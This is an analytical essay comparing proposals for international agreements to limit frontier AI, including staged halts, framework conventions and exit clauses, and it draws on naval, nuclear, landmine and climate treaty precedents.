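In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can lead at all. He argues that they know and care less about AI than the governments they would like to constrain, and that those governments would see any such attempt as a ploy to catch up. He writes that most agreements would be "a farce" without the United States, which produces most frontier models and controls much of the computing supply chain. Yet Washington wants little from other countries on AI, and it could restrain its own companies through domestic rules if it decided to.

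Leicht also thinks early agreements will not last, because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became a political issue, heads of government took over, reopened the compromises officials had reached, and almost let the law fail.

Leicht therefore expects international rules to be narrow, transactional and reactive. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, leaders might meet in a hurry and agree on rules for that problem alone. On this view, experts should prepare short, modular proposals that ministers can adopt quickly and in part. Agreements could only start narrow, and many subjects would never get any rules.

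Leicht's historical cases partly support this. The main naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, four years after the First World War, when Britain could no longer afford the race to build warships and the United States had little need for more. The treaty was narrow at first. It left the number of cruisers unlimited, so navies turned to building those, and in 1930 a treaty signed in London extended the limits to them. The system collapsed after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

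The other case is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States left in 2018, complaining among other things that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran kept complying at first, then complied less as American sanctions tightened. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China could not preserve the deal without the United States, which supports Leicht's claim about American participation. But the American complaint also shows that a narrow scope can give a dissatisfied member a reason to leave.

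The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is the sort of deal Leicht predicted, because it is bilateral and narrow and imposes no obligations. The blinding laser ban fits Leicht's argument less well because it was preventive. But states gave up little by accepting that ban, while the leading AI states would give up a great deal by accepting a limit on frontier AI.

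Scher and colleagues agree that the two leading states are indispensable, but they want a preventive halt. Their proposal has stages, which they offer as one possible path:

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance |
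| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them; other countries make commitments |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect |
| 5–6 | Members work on the safety problems, then build superintelligence once they have solved them |

The full agreement would demand a great deal of its members. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require members to approve and monitor runs above a hundredth of that size, put every cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in a monitored building, and restrict research. The limit for banned runs is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, which was already on the market in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

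This design depends on early steps leading to later ones. The first stage explicitly builds on the 2024 pledge about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to one item from the second stage, the communication channel. That is some progress in two years, but these steps demanded the least of them. They have not announced a promise about cyberattacks or advance notice of training runs.

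Nuclear history gives some support for the plan. The 1991 START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors monitor certain facilities around the clock, which would have been unthinkable when the partial test ban was signed in 1963. But public concern faded after that ban, and it could fade again if Washington and Beijing settle for a hotline.

MIRI argues that a halt could work even if some countries stayed out, as long as its members controlled the chips. Members would deny new chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out, and offer them supervised computing if they joined. Outsiders could still attract researchers from member states or host projects that a member wanted to hide. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained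 the weapons anyway. That treaty is still a fair success despite the four exceptions, but MIRI believes that a single superintelligence built outside an AI agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by its own standard the agreement could not allow even one.

To prevent exceptions, the draft permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. These measures might deter a small country, but the United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Each would have to rely mainly on the other's fear of restarting the race. That fear gives them a stronger reason to comply than Ukraine had under the mine ban, which Russia had not joined, but it works only if both governments think they would be worse off racing.

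### How much to settle at the start

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that governments can start negotiating before they know the exact rules, provided they share a clear goal. Governments had no such goal when they proposed a pandemic agreement in 2021. They agreed that they needed a binding text, but some wanted fairer access to vaccines and others wanted stronger health systems or better supply chains, and the result contains few firm commitments. Nuclear powers, by contrast, all wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Manheim thinks this let them keep adding treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons, and missiles as each problem became pressing.

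According to this argument, narrow agreements can add up to something larger if they serve a common purpose. The Ottawa process supports this, since participants endorsed a ban before they had finished defining a mine, but the early nuclear talks do not. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union made a counterproposal. Manheim says that the two sides agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it. More than twenty years passed before states had a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The 1963 dispute over test inspections was also about method.

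The United States and China do not yet share the goal of stopping frontier AI development, and well-drafted rules would not change that. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop.

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI, a treaty that would set broad aims and general duties, establish regular meetings, and leave most of the rules to protocols that members add later. They fear that a series of separate treaties would instead split the world into an American-led group concerned with model safety and a Chinese-led group concerned with sharing benefits. They also warn that a narrow treaty concluded in haste could lock in an inadequate rule for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

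If states agree on a broad convention first and add protocols later, governments may treat the convention's vague duties as all they ever have to do, and the protocols can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent convention on climate change, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. For the ozone treaties, the gap was only about four months. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) cautions against expecting AI to follow the ozone example, because AI is opaque, spreads easily, changes quickly and depends on private companies.

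Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid treaty, with a wide scope but precise, verifiable duties wherever states already agree. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

The CCW is a framework convention with separate protocols, and its record weakens the case for using that structure for AI. It did bring rival powers into one treaty, as Villalobos and Maas hope an AI convention would, but its members have long been unable to agree on new protocols by consensus. A duty to negotiate would probably not have fixed this. The Biological Weapons Convention included a promise to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons, and that ban was slow to follow. A framework convention on AI would need to let a qualified majority adopt protocols, with each state free to stay out of them. The United States and China might not join on those terms, but under a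 consensus rule either could block any later protocol.

The hybrid also depends on how much common ground governments have. Villalobos and Maas suggest that members could prohibit highly advanced systems that plan over long periods or might pursue goals their makers did not intend. Governments have not agreed on anything close to that. They do agree that AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but a verifier could check very little against that phrase, which comes from a General Assembly resolution.

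*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares governing AI through one central body with using several separate ones. A central body has more authority, avoids duplication and saves small countries the cost of attending a dozen meetings. It is also slow to create and may adapt badly. In trade talks, for example, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues conclude that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having many scattered ones.

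They see some promise in starting with separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, rather than one comprehensive treaty on military AI, so that a powerful country that rejected the whole could still accept a part. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) also prefers cooperation in specific domains to agreement on broad principles. It is based on 714 policy documents from four international organisations, and such documents are better evidence of what governments will discuss than of what they will accept.

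Trade is the most encouraging precedent. Many regional and sectoral agreements eventually came together under the World Trade Organization, but this took decades and had US support throughout. The separate forums on military AI have not begun to come together so far, and the United States has turned against some of them.

Cihon and colleagues add that separate institutions let states move a subject to whichever forum suits them, and that the United States has led most of the successful moves. Rich countries shifted intellectual property into the trade system over the protests of poorer ones. The exceptions include Canada, which moved landmines, and Norway, which moved cluster munitions, both against American wishes. Cihon and colleagues think a similar move on autonomous weapons could speed up progress, but might also produce a weak treaty or one that nobody implements.

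Narrow treaties can also make a related problem worse, as the Montreal Protocol did by encouraging substitutes that warm the climate. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could have a similar effect, because developers would put more effort into improving algorithms and getting more out of models they have already trained.

### How limits would change or end

An army that gives up mines may never want them back, but governments that limited frontier AI would expect to relax the limit one day, because they also want the medicines and economic growth that stronger models might bring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for precedents in earlier arms control and environmental agreements. None of those agreements defines a level of success at which the whole treaty would end. Their exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave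 before then.

A condition for success, which would let members lift the limit, is hard to write. Members could lift it after a set period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident. They could ask a council of experts, but governments might weigh the risks differently. A technical test can also mislead. Finke describes a company whose testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

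Finke recommends starting with a five-year limit on training. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up.

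Scher and colleagues propose making it much harder to leave. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and the others could still act against it afterwards. No great power has accepted terms like these. They would make the agreement last longer, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. Under Finke's easy exit terms, a member could never count on its rivals' restraint for more than four months.

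The two proposals also differ in what happens when the leading states disagree. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can adjust thresholds quickly, but an executive council initially made up of the United States and China can overrule it, and amendments need the council's consensus. The restrictions have no end date, so either country could keep them in force by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's plan, the limit expires unless the members act. A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition for five years and then decline to extend the limit, all without withdrawing or breaking any promise. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase. That would stop a minor member from blocking the decision, but the United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to the group.
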